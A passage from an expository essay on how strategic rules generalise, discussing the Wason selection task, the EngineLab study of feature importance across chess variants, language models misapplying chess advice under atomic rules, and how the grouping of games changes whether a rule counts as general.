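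A defender of the social-contract theory could add a second specialised rule for dangers. Two narrow rules would then cover the cases that Cheng and Holyoak cover with one broad rule, much like the chess-and-Go rule with its two clauses. We can again decide between the accounts by testing a case that neither narrow rule covers, here a permission that involves neither an exchange nor a danger. The school board's need for accurate figures is such a case, as long as the two stories are otherwise equally clear.

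Another candidate is the rule that anyone wearing blue must be over 20, which Cosmides takes from earlier research. Only 25% of people solved this problem when it came before the drinking problem, but many more did when it came after. Cheng and Holyoak could answer that people don't see a rule as a permission when it has no apparent social purpose. Cosmides anticipated this answer and objected that they never define a social purpose. Her objection is fair, because when a broad rule has a vague boundary, as "ball games" did, its defenders can say that every failure falls outside the rule.

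### How seven versions of chess change the value of advice

In *EngineLab* (2026), Gu and Yuan measured how broadly strategic advice applies across seven versions of chess. They gave simple chess programs different combinations of features, such as counting material or available moves, and had the programs play one another in tournaments.

The *EngineLab* code repository, by tianyi-gu, describes the rules. It covers standard chess, a version with shuffled starting positions, and one in which White begins with 36 pawns and no king. In king of the hill, a player can also win by moving the king to one of the four central squares, and in three-check by giving check three times. In atomic chess, a capture causes an explosion that also removes the capturing piece and any neighbouring pieces except pawns. In antichess, players must capture when they can, and the first to lose every piece wins.

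Gu and Yuan measured each feature's importance with the Banzhaf power index, which political scientists use to measure how often one voter's decision changes the result of a vote. Here it is the average change in a program's score when the feature is added to every possible combination of the others:

index of a feature = average of [score with the feature − score without it]

The table gives an invented example with three features, where the one under test is mobility, the number of available moves.

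| Other features in the program | Score without mobility | Score with mobility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Material | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| King safety | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Material and king safety | 60 | 55 | −5 |

The index for mobility is (20 + 10 + 5 − 5) / 4 = 7.5. With 11 features, each index is an average over 1,024 such comparisons. A positive index means the feature helps on average, even if it hurts in some combinations.

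Six of the 11 features changed sign between variants, so advice that helped in one version of chess was harmful in another. The most important feature also differed in five of the seven variants. Gu and Yuan then let a learning program start with what had worked in one variant and continue in another, for all 42 ordered pairs. This reliably hurt when the two variants had opposite aims, and it helped when they were similar.

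A negative index doesn't always mean that the opposite advice would be good, even for material in antichess, where a change of sign would make sense. In tianyi-gu's repository, each program gives all its features equal weight, so a mediocre feature can lower the score by reducing the influence of better ones. The repository lists 12 features, one more than the published abstract, and they include both "own material minus opponent's" and "opponent's material minus own". These two should cancel in any program that has both, so in half of all combinations, the effect attributed to material comes from cancelling its opposite. The indices measure how useful the advice was to these programs, and a program that could adjust its weights might get different results.

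Language models have also applied advice from standard chess to variants where it doesn't hold. When GPT-4o, now an old model, predicted the ranking of features from each variant's rules, its rankings had a correlation of 0.08 with the measured ones, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* reports a test of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 200 positions under both standard and atomic rules. Their mistakes reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules. The test used positions where the best play differs under the two sets of rules, so the ratio would probably be smaller in ordinary positions. In the most common failure, a model applied the atomic rules correctly in part of its reasoning, then chose a move that ignored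 them.

### Two ways to group four games

With measurements like these, we can describe a rule without first deciding whether it is general. Suppose a program uses three rules to play chess, draughts and a "losing" version of each, in which players try to get rid of their pieces. A tester removes one rule at a time and measures the change in the program's win rate, in percentage points. A negative number means that the program won less often without the rule. The figures are invented.

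| Rule removed | Chess | Draughts | Losing chess | Losing draughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep more pieces than the opponent | −20 | −18 | +15 | +12 |
| Bring knights to the centre early | −7 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Keep many moves available | −8 | −9 | −12 | −10 |

Draughts has no knights, so removing the knight rule makes no difference there. If each win rate comes from 1,000 games, the standard error of a change is at most about 2.2 points, so the other changes are all too large to be due to chance.

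Suppose a rule counts as general if it helps in at least one game from every domain, and as domain-specific if it helps in only one domain. One person groups the four games by equipment, pairing chess with losing chess and draughts with losing draughts. Another groups them by aim, pairing chess with draughts and losing chess with losing draughts.

| Rule | Domains divided by equipment | Domains divided by aim |
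|---|---|---|
| Keep more pieces than the opponent | general | domain-specific |
| Bring knights to the centre early | domain-specific | general |
| Keep many moves available | general | general |

The piece rule and the knight rule swap labels, although the programs' play and the measurements have not changed. Both ways of dividing the games are reasonable. Someone who makes chess sets would divide them by equipment, and someone who studies strategy would probably divide them by aims.

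Requiring a general rule to help in every game would avoid the swap. Only "keep many moves available" would then count as general, however the games were grouped. But the piece rule and the knight rule would both be "not general", which hides that they help in different games. Adding one game in which having many moves available is harmful would also leave no general rules.

The tester can instead report the scope directly: "Keeping more pieces than the opponent added 20 points in chess and 18 in draughts, and took away 15 in losing chess and 12 in losing draughts." Both people can accept this sentence and work out their own label from it. It is also more useful than an average over the four games, which is 2.75 points for the piece rule and 3.25 for the knight rule. Those averages make the rules look about equally useful, which would badly mislead someone who wanted to play only ordinary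 draughts.

### Choosing the columns and the rows

A table of scopes covers only the games in it. To predict a fifth game, the tester has to decide which of the four it most resembles, which again means choosing between equipment and aims. A new losing game with a chess set is like losing chess in both equipment and aim, so the prediction is easy. A game with chess pieces in which the aim is to surround territory isn't much like any of the four. A tester can reduce the problem by drawing the games at random from a larger class, but someone still has to define the class and decide how to weight its members.

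The rows also depend on how the tester describes the strategy. "Move the piece count in whichever direction the aim requires" works in all four games, but "Keep more pieces if that helps you win, and fewer if it helps you lose the game" makes no sense in losing chess, where a player wins by losing pieces. If the program already switches direction when the aim changes, the first wording is a better description of its strategy, and its row would have four negative numbers. If the program always tries to keep its pieces, that wording is false. Measurement can show whether the program switches, but not whether a program that does has one rule with a condition or two rules and a switch between them, which is the grain problem again.

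Removing a rule can also mean different things. The programs in *EngineLab* have separate features that a tester can delete, whereas a trained network may spread a rule over many neurons that also have other functions. Even with separate features, the effect of deleting one depends on which others remain, as it did for mobility in the invented example for the Banzhaf index. Averaging over all combinations of features gives one number, but someone studying a particular agent needs the result for the combination that agent has. The result also depends on the opponent, since keeping many moves available may help a lot against a player who sets traps and hardly at all against one who moves at random.
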